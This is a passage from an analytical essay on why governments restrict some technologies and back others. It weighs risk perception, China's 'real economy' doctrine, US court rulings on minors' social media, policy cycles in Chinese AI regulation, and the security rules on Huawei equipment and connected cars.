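Officials may be responding to the harm voters fear instead of the harm researchers measure. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people judged hazards ranging from nuclear power to bicycles. Experts' judgements closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused, but other people's did not. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

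Slovic found that two qualities explained much of the difference. One, which he called "dread", combined a feeling of having no control with the possibility of catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, based on how new it was, how hard it was to observe and how slowly its effects appeared. Dread mattered more for policy, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

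Cars are familiar and drivers feel in charge of them, but a parent may see social media as something new that reaches their child through a private screen and whose effects may not show for years. Slovic wrote before social media existed, so this is only an extension of his findings, but it would explain why parents demand age limits for apps more often than lower speed limits.

Such fears can grow out of proportion to the danger. Kasperson and colleagues argued that news reports, campaigners and conversations can amplify a minor risk until it has large effects on society and the economy, or play down a serious one. For example, one teenager's death after blackmail on social media may alarm more parents than a year of crash statistics.

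Harm to the mind can also attract too little attention, because it is hard to see. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction. They suggested that this was partly because such threats are less tangible than others. If regulators had the same bias, they would do too little about persuasive products.

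Slovic found that people want limits on technologies that feel uncontrollable, in the sense that they can't protect themselves. This is different from a government being unable to see or stop something, so the finding supports the control view less than it seems to. Nuclear power is frightening partly because people living near a reactor can do nothing about a leak, but it is one of the easiest technologies for a state to control because it has a few large sites, licensed operators and permanent inspectors. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after decades of public opposition, while it was still burning coal, which kills hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity. Neither measured harm nor a loss of state control can explain that decision.

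The reverse also happens. China blocked Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in 2021. The app had caused no public alarm, and its users chose it because it made them feel safer, but the authorities could not read their messages.

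## The view that states back whatever adds to national production

The production view explains the difference by officials' goals rather than the fears emphasized in the control and harm views. Officials want a country that makes most of what it needs, exports plenty and does not rely on a rival for anything essential. Chips, batteries and machines bring exports, skilled jobs and military strength. Another game or chat app brings much less of these, so a government has little reason to subsidize it and loses little by restricting it.

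Greg Ip's distinction between nice-to-have and need-to-have technology rests on the argument that states back whatever adds to national production. He told Marketplace that China needs state-of-the-art chips and the best electric cars and batteries if it wants to remain the world's largest manufacturer. Investors had other priorities, and before internet shares fell in 2021 they valued Alibaba 20 times as highly as one heavily subsidised Chinese chipmaker.

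The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, suggested that China's leaders may not trust such valuations. They may think internet companies profit mainly because they arrived first and everyone already uses them, not because they make anything better. His larger guess was that the leaders care more about national power than about profit. Shopping apps don't supply the materials, engines, fuel and chips that an army needs.

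One way to tell whether a country needs a technology is to ask what would happen if foreigners stopped selling it. If foreign studios withdrew their games from China, players would complain and buy Chinese ones. When the US restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, Chinese companies had nothing as good to buy instead.

The technology analyst Dan Wang, whose annual letters Smith drew on, gave a reason to worry about even harmless apps. In his 2019 letter, Wang wrote that internet companies draw clever young people away from materials science and chipmaking into improving advertisements and developing games. If so, some of a successful game company's programmers would otherwise have designed chips, a loss that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. In a later passage that (Roughly) Daily reproduces, Wang adds that the Chinese state has long valued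 resilience over efficiency. By that standard, a factory that earns a poor return may still be worth having in case imports stop.

Smith and Wang inferred motives from outside, and some of their evidence also fits other views. When a state-run newspaper called games "spiritual opium" in August 2021, Smith counted it as evidence for the production view. But the phrase fits the harm view better, because people object to opium for ruining those who take it, not for adding too little to national output.

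### From Marx to the five-year plan

For years, Chinese leaders have described their priorities by distinguishing the real economy, which produces goods and useful services, from the fictitious economy of finance and speculation. English translations often call the fictitious economy the "virtual economy", which is misleading because the Chinese term has little to do with being online.

China Policy's *Beijing is talking about the real economy again* traces the idea to what Karl Marx called "fictitious capital", meaning claims on future income that people can trade without producing anything. If a company builds a factory for 100 million yuan and its shares then triple in price, the shareholders are richer on paper, but the factory makes no more than before.

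Cheng Siwei, a senior legislator, brought the concept into Chinese policy in the late 1990s, after the Asian financial crisis. Yi Gang, who later ran the central bank, challenged it in a 2002 essay he co-wrote, "Finance is not virtual economy". The objection is reasonable, since a bank that moves savings to a good factory does useful work. Zhou Xiaochuan, another former central bank governor, said in 2021 that officials had never settled the question.

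China's leaders acted on the idea anyway. A national conference on finance in 2017 made it a rule that finance should serve production, and another in 2023 listed it among eight principles for the financial system. In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership put strengthening the real economy first among 12 tasks for 2026 to 2030, according to People's Daily Online's *China makes strengthening the real economy top priority for 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025).

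The Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, devoted much of its issue of 16 May 2026 to the subject. The issue opened with Xi Jinping's *Strengthening, Optimizing and Expanding the Real Economy*, a collection of 15 remarks from 2016 to 2025. In the earliest, Xi says China cannot copy countries that rely heavily on the fictitious economy, because no other country could supply the daily needs of more than 1.3 billion people. In 2018 he complained that manufacturing's share of the economy was falling too fast for a country that was still industrialising. In 2024 he warned that finance would sooner or later cause a crisis if it expanded for its own sake.

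In the same issue, Li Lecheng, the industry minister, wrote that manufacturing had fallen from about 32% of GDP in 2006 to 24.7% in 2025, and called the current level reasonable. Mo Wangui, of the central bank's research institute, admitted in the issue that investors crowd into well-established companies while young ones go short of money.

Xi's statements are much better evidence of motive than Smith's guess, because he made them to officials whose job was to carry them out. They explain why the state backs factories and distrusts speculation, but not why it limits games, because the doctrine doesn't exclude games from the real economy. In the China Daily article *What is "real economy"?*, Zhong (2025) counts leisure and entertainment services as part of the real economy and says e-commerce "absolutely belongs" there too. Mei Hong, the president of the China Computer Federation, says the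 same of software and telecoms, according to China Policy. The fictitious economy consists mainly of finance, so of the technologies that China restricts, only crypto clearly belongs to it.

### The rule on tokenised assets

Officials had to apply the doctrine to a hard case in February 2026, when they wrote rules for tokenised assets. Such a token is a digital certificate that gives its holder a share in an asset or its income. In 2024, for example, Ant's technology arm helped LongShine raise money in Hong Kong with tokens that pay holders part of the future revenue from electric-car charging stations, according to Caixin's *China Carves Out a Narrow Path for Offshore Asset Tokenization* (2026). A bitcoin, by contrast, gives its owner no claim on anybody's income.

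Less reputable tokens followed. China Policy's *Beijing establishes a clear regulatory structure on RWA* describes unlicensed promoters in China who sold tokens based on shop rents, unpaid invoices and royalties, and promised high returns. The February notice that renewed the crypto ban dealt with the different products as follows.

| Product | In mainland China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin | Banned as a business | Chinese companies need approval to issue them |
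| Stablecoin tied to the yuan | Banned as a business | Anyone needs approval to issue one |
| Token based on a Chinese asset | Banned, except on approved financial infrastructure | Allowed after filing with the securities regulator |

The rules allow a Chinese company to ask permission to issue a cryptocurrency abroad, but Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*, think an ordinary business is highly unlikely to get it. Only the last row describes a practical route.

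China Policy interprets this as an example of the doctrine. In its view, officials allow a token abroad only if real productive capacity in China backs it, and refuse a purely financial claim presented as an asset. They would therefore allow the charging-station tokens but not a new coin.

China's rules on asset-backed tokens are looser than this view suggests. Charltons' *China's Regulatory Position on Virtual Currencies and RWA* (2026) lists six grounds for refusal, including a threat to national security, a recent conviction for corruption and a dispute over who owns the asset. None concerns whether the asset produces anything. To qualify as an asset-backed token, a product needs cash flow from a Chinese asset, which could be a concert hall or a battery plant. The notice also covers tokens that are simply a form of foreign debt.

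The rules follow the principle of "same business, same risk, same rules", as Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Rules on Real-World Asset (RWA) Tokenization*. Officials treat a token that works like a bond as a bond, regardless of the technology. The rules therefore separate tokens that are claims on something that earns money from coins with no such claim, and they keep the first kind under supervision. Officials could still favour factories when deciding which filings to accept, but the rules do not require it. Liao and colleagues attribute China's approach to a concern for social stability and financial risk, which has more to do with control and harm than with production.

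### Chips in America and Europe

American and European leaders also argue for domestic chip production, without drawing on Marxism. When President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, his administration pointed out that the US made only about a tenth of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones. Most of the advanced chips came from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The act also barred companies that took the money from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, a condition it would not have needed if it were meant only to create jobs at home.

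In 2021, a chip shortage forced carmakers in Europe to halt production, sometimes because they lacked parts that cost very little. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that year that making chips in Europe was a matter of "tech sovereignty" as well as competitiveness. This is the need-to-have argument again, since a missing chip can stop a car plant.

Ip told Marketplace that many people in Germany and Japan feel the same way about their own manufacturing. He thought the difference between the US and China was that private investors ultimately decide which American companies get capital, while in China the state does. That difference has narrowed since the US government became a large shareholder in Intel in 2025.

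But American and European governments use the production argument only to support industries, not to restrict them. They subsidize chip plants because chips are essential, but they do not limit games for being inessential. The EU even gives grants to game studios. The argument therefore seems to explain why many countries promote certain technologies, but the evidence that it explains restrictions comes almost entirely from China.

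### Does hard technology need soft technology?

Some analysts reject the division between "hard" and "soft" technology. Zhou Xin, a columnist at the South China Morning Post, argues in *China's soft technology power is as important as its physical hardware* that the two depend on each other. Zhou writes that mobile payments are not especially advanced but quickly made China a largely cashless society. Zhou adds that the Soviet Union collapsed partly because it spent too much on rockets and weapons while its people wanted more comfortable lives.

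The history of chips supports Zhou. Nvidia began in the 1990s by making graphics chips for video games. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two of its gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition program that helped set off the current AI boom. An official who had tried in 2000 to move talent from games to serious computing might have slowed the development of chips that serious computing later needed. China has a similar example in bitcoin mining. In 2022, a year after the country banned it, the analysis company TechInsights took apart a mining machine and found a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, the most advanced it had seen from the company.

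Games also earn money abroad. Chinese games brought in about $18.6 billion from overseas in 2024, by the industry's own count, and in 2025 the commerce ministry included game exports in a plan to develop trade in services. Chip exports earned far more, almost $160 billion, but China spent more than twice that on imported chips. Defenders of the production view can reply that the import bill is a reason to subsidize chips, because a country that depends on foreign chips is vulnerable in a way that a country with too few games is not. That is a good reason for subsidies, but it doesn't justify holding back an industry that earns foreign currency and needs few imports.

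Chinese leaders do not seem to want to hold back digital technology in general. On 18 October 2021, seven weeks after the government announced the gaming curfew, Xi told the Politburo that he had long considered the digital economy very important. ChinaTalk's *Where does China's digital economy go from here?* reports that Xi wanted to use digital tools in factories and farming, and to stop platforms from building monopolies. Three months later, the government set a target of raising the digital economy's share of GDP from 7.8% in 2020 to 10% in 2025.

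Chinese policy favours software that makes factories more productive, so a technology's use matters more than whether it is software. A columnist in The Wire China admits to having first believed the "easy narrative" that China was turning from soft technology to hard. That narrative is appealing partly because Chinese has separate words for "internet" companies and "science and technology" companies.

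### From low priority to restriction

A government that thinks games are useless can simply decline to pay for them. The production view can explain why a government limits games only if they also use up something that production needs, such as electricity, capital, engineers or children's time.

The production view best explains the objection to crypto's use of electricity. The planning agency complained that crypto mining used a lot of energy and contributed little to the economy, which is almost exactly the production view's argument. The view is less able to explain the objection to crypto's use of capital. Xi has often warned about money that circulates within finance, but the central bank's notice against crypto trading emphasised fraud, gambling and people's losses rather than the factories investors could have funded.

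If officials wanted to move engineers out of the games industry, the curfew was a poor way to do it. It cost Tencent so little that the company had no reason to dismiss anyone, and regulators dropped a planned cap on adults' spending that would have hurt much more. The freeze on new games did put real pressure on studios, but only until it ended.

The production view might still explain the gaming curfew as a way to give children more time to study. The official who explained the curfew did mention schoolwork, and a child who studies more may become a better engineer. But China had banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects the month before. Smith suggests in Noahpinion that the production view helps explain that ban too, though he allows that there were other reasons. If the view can explain both limiting games so that children study more and limiting tutoring so that they study less,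 it can't predict how a government will regulate children's time.

The eight technologies in the earlier table of harms provide a rough check on the whole view. If we rank them from least to most useful to the economy, with crypto at the bottom and factory machinery and chips at the top, the rank correlation with China's restriction scores is 0.87. Harm minus benefits gives the same correlation, so we cannot use this comparison to choose between the two explanations. The result also depends heavily on the ranking. Coal still generates more than half of China's electricity, and one could reasonably put coal power and cars above chips and machinery, which would lower the correlation to 0.48.

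The timing of the limits is also a problem for this view. Hofman (2021), in *China's crackdown aims to reorient its tech sector*, thought Beijing was pushing companies from the consumer internet towards hard technology, and warned that this might damage the entrepreneurial energy that had made them successful. If the doctrine had driven the limits, they should have lasted as long as it did. Xi repeated the doctrine in 2022, 2023 and 2024, yet over the same years regulators approved more and more games and let Didi back into the app stores. According to Sinocism, in June 2026, a month after its issue on the real economy, *Qiushi* published a commentary that called internet platforms an important carrier of "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for advanced industry.

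## The view that courts, lobbies, voters and the economic cycle decide

For decades the United States did roughly the reverse of what China did in 2021. An American could launch a social network without anyone's permission. A drug company had to convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine was safe and effective, which usually took years. A carmaker needed a federal certificate that its new models met emissions limits, and a company needed an air permit before building a large, polluting factory.

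Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, has argued for years that the US left the world of "bits", meaning computers and the internet, almost unregulated while heavily regulating the world of "atoms". He thinks this helps explain why software improved so much faster than transport, energy or medicine. That explanation is doubtful, because software has other advantages, such as costing almost nothing to copy. Thiel was also Facebook's first outside investor, so he had an interest in light rules for bits. But his description of the rules is accurate enough. A new drug scores 3 for restriction, while American social media scores 1 and games score 0.

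The control, harm and production views don't predict this. On the harm view, the US and China should have treated feeds similarly, since feeds were about as absorbing in California as in Shanghai. On the control view, American officials should have been keener on restrictions than Chinese officials, since they had less power over feeds. The production view does better, since internet companies earned the US a great deal of money, but it can't explain why the country made it hard for its own factories to operate.

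On the institutions view, how a government treats a technology depends on who demands a restriction and who can block it. That in turn depends on whether the law protects what the technology does, how well the affected companies organise, whether a rival country owns them, and how alarmed the public is. China has neither independent courts nor competitive elections, so a version of the view for China gives more weight to the state of the economy.

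### Section 230

In 1991 a federal court dismissed a defamation claim against CompuServe, an early online service that did not check what others published there. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, because Prodigy removed some messages and so was acting as a publisher. Together, the rulings gave companies a good reason not to remove users' posts.

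Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else has posted, and a service that removes material in good faith keeps this protection. Someone defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user but not Meta. A newspaper that printed the same words in a reader's letter could be liable.

Congress intended some regulation of the internet. The act that contained Section 230 also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 1997 but left Section 230's protection for companies in place. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that platforms enjoy "greater protections from suit than nearly any other industry", a remark that the California Assembly quoted in a 2026 analysis.

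The protection covers what other people post, but not what a company does itself. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Georgia could stop platforms from using minors' personal data to target advertisements at them, because the platforms do the targeting themselves (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). Lawyers had already used this gap in the Los Angeles trial that Meta and Google lost in March, where they attacked the platforms' design instead of the posts (Bloomberg Government, *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*).

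The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has defended Section 230, told Bloomberg Government that the trials might end up "entirely vaporized". Legis1 reports that senators from both parties are sponsoring a bill that would end Section 230 after two years.

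### The First Amendment cases

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a bigger obstacle to restrictions. Judges uphold a state's factory safety rule if the state had a reasonable ground for it, and they nearly always find one, but they apply one of two stricter tests to rules that limit speech.

- **Strict scrutiny** applies if the rule depends on what people are saying. The state needs a compelling reason and must choose the least restrictive way of acting on it. Few laws pass.
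- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies if the rule ignores content. It must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Many laws pass.

In 2011 the Supreme Court used the strict test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which helps explain why American games still score 0. The closest American equivalent to China's gaming curfew is a Virginia law that would have limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent chose otherwise. DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked the law on 27 February 2026.

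NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and X, brought the challenge. It has sued over most state laws that limit children's use of social media, and at first it nearly always won. NetChoice's *Motion to Stay Issuance of Mandate* (2026) lists laws that judges had blocked in Utah, Louisiana, Arkansas, Georgia, Virginia and Nebraska.

But the states have started to win. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites by six votes to three. Bloomberg Government expected the ruling to encourage similar laws elsewhere (*Age Verification Ruling Tees Up Social Media Clash*, 2025). That August, the Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law while the case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the order but thought the law was probably unconstitutional (Howe, *Supreme Court allows restrictions on children's access to social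 media*, 2025). In July 2026 the Court also temporarily let Texas require parents' permission before minors download most apps (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026).

Florida and Georgia then won on consecutive days in October, in the same appeals court but for different reasons. Florida bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. The judges thought the law would probably pass the intermediate test, partly because it covers only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with addictive features, according to *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (White, 2026). Georgia won mainly because NetChoice had asked the court to throw out the whole law without showing how the law affected every kind of website it covers, so a narrower challenge could still succeed.

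Ohio's law, which requires a parent's consent for under-16s, divided the judges most. Two of the three thought the strict test applied, and only one of those two, Judge Eric Clay, thought the law passed it. The third ruled for Ohio because she wanted more facts about each website, so the state won by two votes to one. The law remains on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to MLex's *NetChoice gets time to seek Supreme Court review* (2026). MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reports that NetChoice has also won a chance to try again to block Tennessee's law. On 13 November NetChoice sued New York over a law requiring warning labels, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls "state-scripted".

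Courts reached different results under the First Amendment between 2024 and 2026, although its text did not change. Some of the change came from new Supreme Court rulings, and some probably came from concern about children. Judge Clay's opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) begins with several pages on harm, which cover sleep, depression and an estimate that six platforms earn $11 billion a year from advertising to American minors. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *netchoice* coverage that the court had fallen for a moral panic and ignored contrary evidence. Whoever is right, judges had to weigh the evidence of harm, so the legal explanation partly depends on the harm view.

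### Who lobbies, and who owns the company

A rule that would cost a few companies a lot gives them a strong reason to organise against it. It might help millions of people, but each of them has much less at stake. According to Legis1, Meta spent about $7.3 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, a small fraction of what a change in Section 230 could cost it.

Lobbying helps explain which Chinese gaming rules survived. Tencent had little reason to fight the children's curfew but much to lose from the cap on adults' spending, which regulators dropped. Lobbying may also explain why governments treat crypto so differently. In the United States, unlike in China, companies can spend money to influence elections. Crypto companies and their backers put well over $100 million into the 2024 American elections, and in July 2025 Congress passed a stablecoin law the industry wanted.

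But rich companies also lose. Dream11 could not save its paid contests in India, and Meta could not stop Australia's age limit. Foreign ownership may be part of the reason in Australia, since nearly all the services it restricts belong to foreign companies whose workers and shareholders mostly don't vote there. But China has restricted Tencent, a Chinese company, so domestic ownership doesn't guarantee protection.

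A company from a rival country is easier still to restrict. American judges blocked Virginia's one-hour limit, but the Supreme Court upheld the far more drastic TikTok law, whose stated ground was Chinese control. When Montana tried to ban TikTok on the same ground, a federal judge blocked the ban in 2023, partly because foreign policy is the federal government's responsibility.

However, fear of foreign ownership applies to industrial technology as well as persuasive technology. The US restricts both Chinese hardware and TikTok. Fear of a rival explains which suppliers a government excludes, but not why it subsidises chip plants rather than game studios.

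### Waves of alarm

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. The psychologist Amy Orben uses this example in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), which argues that society keeps repeating the same four steps.

1. Young people take up a new technology, and adults blame it for problems they already worry about.
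2. Politicians come under pressure to act and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no general theory of how such technologies affect people. They repeat old debates and old mistakes.
4. The evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy. By then a newer technology has attracted the alarm, and the cycle begins again.

Concern moved from radio to comic books, television, video games and social media. The theory explains why governments concentrate on media that children use, and why they act before the evidence is settled. It also predicts that concern about a technology will fade when the next one arrives, whether or not the first proved harmful. South Korea repealed its curfew on computer games after teenagers had moved to phones, which fits that prediction quite well.

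Orben's theory doesn't show that the alarm is mistaken. People were largely wrong to worry about radio, but that is weak evidence about infinite scroll. The theory also doesn't cover crypto, where people worry mainly about harm to adults, or predict which alarms become law. For example, after Senate hearings on comic books in 1954, American publishers censored themselves and Congress passed no ban.

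A broad public preference may not be enough to decide policy either. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of imaginary AI policies that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, who enforced them, and whether they were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it aimed at safety. This preference was strong in the US, though in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Yet Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, fits what people want least well of all the major approaches. If public opinion decided these questions directly, the US would be one of the stricter countries. Voters probably have more influence when a frightening issue gets their attention, as children's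 safety has, than when they only hold an opinion.

### Dangerous dogs and radon

In *The Government of Risk* (2001), the political scientist Christopher Hood and his colleagues Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin tested explanations like these on risks unrelated to the internet. They studied nine sets of British rules. Three covered dangerous dogs, local roads and the release of convicted paedophiles. The other six covered radon at home and at work, benzene in the street and at work, and pesticides in food and in water.

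The researchers described each set of rules by how officials gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour. They then compared the rules with the predictions of three theories. The first is that governments step in only where markets and courts can't deal with a risk, the second is that they respond to public opinion, and the third is that they respond to organised interests. None of the three explained every case, and the researchers also had to look at how officials worked, including how they tried to avoid blame.

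Governments sometimes regulate a small danger more strictly than a much larger one, as Britain did with dogs and radon. In 1991, within months of several savage attacks, Parliament effectively banned the ownership of pit bull terriers, although dogs killed very few people. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, was causing an estimated 2,000 lung-cancer deaths a year, mostly because of exposure at home. The government gave householders advice about radon and let them decide whether to act on it.

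Employers had a legal duty to limit radon in workplaces, but householders had no such duty at home. The gas is the same in both places, so its properties can't explain the difference. An inspector can hold an employer responsible, whereas rules for private houses would have imposed costs on millions of voters. The reluctance to make householders act resembles American reluctance to restrict platforms, because both depend more on who would have to obey than on the hazard itself.

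The study covered only Britain, so every case shared the same courts and Parliament. It is therefore better evidence about opinion and lobbying than about constitutions, and it doesn't show how Britain's rules would have looked with an equivalent of the First Amendment.

### China's policy cycle

The institutions view has to be adapted for a country where no court can overrule the leadership. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically and economically strong, because they think the country can withstand it. When they feel weak, they loosen control and look to technology for growth.

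| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the US or ahead in important areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% | Campaign against internet companies, and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
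| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in mid-2023 | Softer rules on generative AI, and a delay to a general AI law |
| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | Strong again, after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | New labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek, alongside a drive to spread AI through industry |

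Different agencies led in different periods. The science ministry coordinated the early investment, and the Cyberspace Administration led the crackdown. In the third period the planning agency gained influence, and it was listed second among the seven signatories of the 2023 rules for generative AI.

This account differs most clearly from the control view on China's 2023 rules for generative AI. In late 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and ChatGPT showed that a program could produce fluent answers that nobody had approved in advance. If the control view were right, leaders afraid of losing control should have imposed strict rules. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 was strict, requiring all training data and answers to be true and accurate, which no company could guarantee. Scholars then proposed changes at roundtables and in articles,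 Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was considerably softer. If regulation follows the economic cycle, a government worried about growth and about falling behind would be expected to soften its rules in this way.

Singer and Sheehan also explain the softening in a way that fits the control view. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so one forbidden answer about Taiwan does much less political damage than a post that millions of people share. Officials may have loosened the rules partly because they had decided chatbots were less of a threat than they first thought.

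The cycle also fits its own periods imperfectly. Singer and Sheehan describe 2025 as the first time since 2017 that economic strength and technological confidence had diverged. But they had already diverged in the first period, when the economy was growing well and leaders still thought China was behind in AI. Policy was permissive then, which suggests that confidence about technology matters more than growth, though it is hard to be sure from only four periods. The account also makes no firm prediction for the period since 2025, as Singer and Sheehan more or less admit when they say that Beijing has become harder to anticipate.

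For games and crypto, the economic cycle explains the severity of regulation better than it explains the choice of targets. In the weak years, approvals of new games recovered and Didi came back, as the cycle would lead us to expect, but the children's gaming curfew and the crypto ban stayed. Support for hardware did not follow the cycle at all. The state funded chips in all four periods, even at the height of the crackdown.

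### Similar targets under different constitutions

China, Vietnam, Australia and several American states all limit children's use of social media. Their courts, elections and lobbies are very different, so these can't explain the limits they share.

Worried parents explain the spread of these restrictions better than governments copying each other does. Every country has such parents, and even unelected officials pay attention to them. China's press administration cited parents' complaints when it tightened the gaming curfew. Ministers in Europe did study Australia's law before proposing their own, but China and Vietnam had restrictions before Australia's took effect, and copying doesn't explain why so many governments wanted to copy this particular law. If parents are the common cause, though, the explanation depends on what they fear, which is a question for the harm view.

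The American cases suggest that the explanations fit together, with elected politicians choosing what to restrict and courts deciding whether the restriction survives. Legislators in at least ten states, including Ohio, Florida, Georgia, Virginia and Utah, passed limits on minors' use of social media, much as Australia's Parliament did, but judges kept many of those laws from taking effect. France's Parliament also voted for a ban, and the Constitutional Council struck it down. The United States therefore differs from other countries on social media more because of its courts than because its legislators want something different, at least since states began passing these laws.

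Support for hardware is harder to explain through institutions. Chip companies lobby, and a factory brings jobs to a district, which gives its elected representative a reason to vote for subsidies. But Vietnam's leaders offer chipmakers tax incentives and land without facing competitive elections. No constitution requires a government to pay half the cost of a chip plant, as India's government does, or protects a chip plant from regulation by treating it as speech. Institutions can explain why South Korea uses tax credits while China buys shares, but the production view better explains why both want the factories.

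## Cases that separate control from economic value

Technologies that are valuable but hard to control, or easy to control but of little economic value, help distinguish the control view from the production view. Government support for factories fits both views equally well, because a state can inspect a factory and close it, and the factory also adds to production. China's ban on crypto business also fits both, since officials there regard crypto as hard to control and economically useless.

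| | Officials can control it | Officials doubt they can control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds a lot to production** | Domestic chip and battery plants. Both views predict support. | Huawei network equipment, Chinese connected cars, foreign drones. The control view predicts restriction, and the production view predicts acceptance. |
| **Adds little to production** | Dollar stablecoins, approved games, state media apps, private tutoring. The control view predicts tolerance, and the production view predicts neglect or restriction. | Crypto mixing services. Both views predict restriction. |

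The prediction for foreign hardware is less clear than it appears in the table. A cheap Chinese car is useful to its American buyer but costs Ford a sale, so a government that cared only about national production might ban it too. Cases provide better evidence when the country has no manufacturer to protect, or when the foreign company would build its product there.

In all three hardware cases, officials fear control by a foreign government. The US government doesn't ban American cars, though they also collect data and accept updates over the internet. These cases can show whether officials will give up something valuable because a rival could control it, but not whether they dislike uncontrollable technology in general.

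### Huawei's network equipment

A mobile network depends on its supplier for years after installation because the supplier writes and updates the software. Officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to send an update with hidden code that would copy messages or shut the network down in a crisis. Inspectors can check one version of the software, but the next update replaces it.

From 2010, Britain had Huawei's code examined at a centre that the company paid for and British intelligence supervised. In 2019 the centre's overseers could offer only limited assurance about the security of Huawei's equipment, and they blamed the problems on poor engineering, not Chinese interference. The government still decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks.

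In May 2020 the US cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute chips. In July the British government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had already installed by the end of 2027. It expected its limits on Huawei to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

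Australia barred Huawei in 2018 and Britain did so in 2020, though neither had a large maker of network equipment to protect. Sweden did have one, Ericsson, but its chief executive lobbied against the Swedish ban of 2020 because the company stood to lose sales in China. All three governments accepted an economic cost to keep a foreign state out of their networks, which is strong evidence that concern about foreign control drives such policies. American pressure may explain much of Britain's decision, but it explains Australia's less well because Australia acted before the United States imposed its main restrictions.

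The rest of Europe moved more slowly. The EU's 2020 guidelines on 5G security were voluntary, and governments applied them unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules on "high-risk" suppliers (Euronews, 2026). Operators would have to phase out those suppliers' components, and the most serious violations could cost a company 7% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). Another law firm, CMS, asks whether the proposal amounts to sovereignty or protectionism. Ericsson and Finland's Nokia would gain from it, but European governments would have had little reason to hesitate for six years if they had mainly wanted to help those two companies.

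### Connected cars

A carmaker can use a connected car's internet link to fix faults without a garage visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the American rule on Chinese and Russian connected cars, describes how a foreign government could misuse that link. Data from many cars could reveal where important infrastructure is or how police and ambulances move around. Someone with remote access could also brake a car or switch off its engine, and several disabled cars could block a main road.

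The bureau argues that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to help its security services, and that it makes them report software flaws to the authorities before fixing them. The bureau cites past Chinese hacking of American infrastructure, but its argument about cars is mainly a prediction.

The scope of the rule offers some evidence of motive. The bureau first considered six systems, including battery management. After comments from companies and its own analysis, it kept only automated driving software and the system that connects the car to outside networks. China dominates the battery industry, so an official who mainly wanted to exclude Chinese parts would have had good reason to keep battery systems in the rule. The rule also affected Ford, an American company, which had to ask permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car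 rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026).

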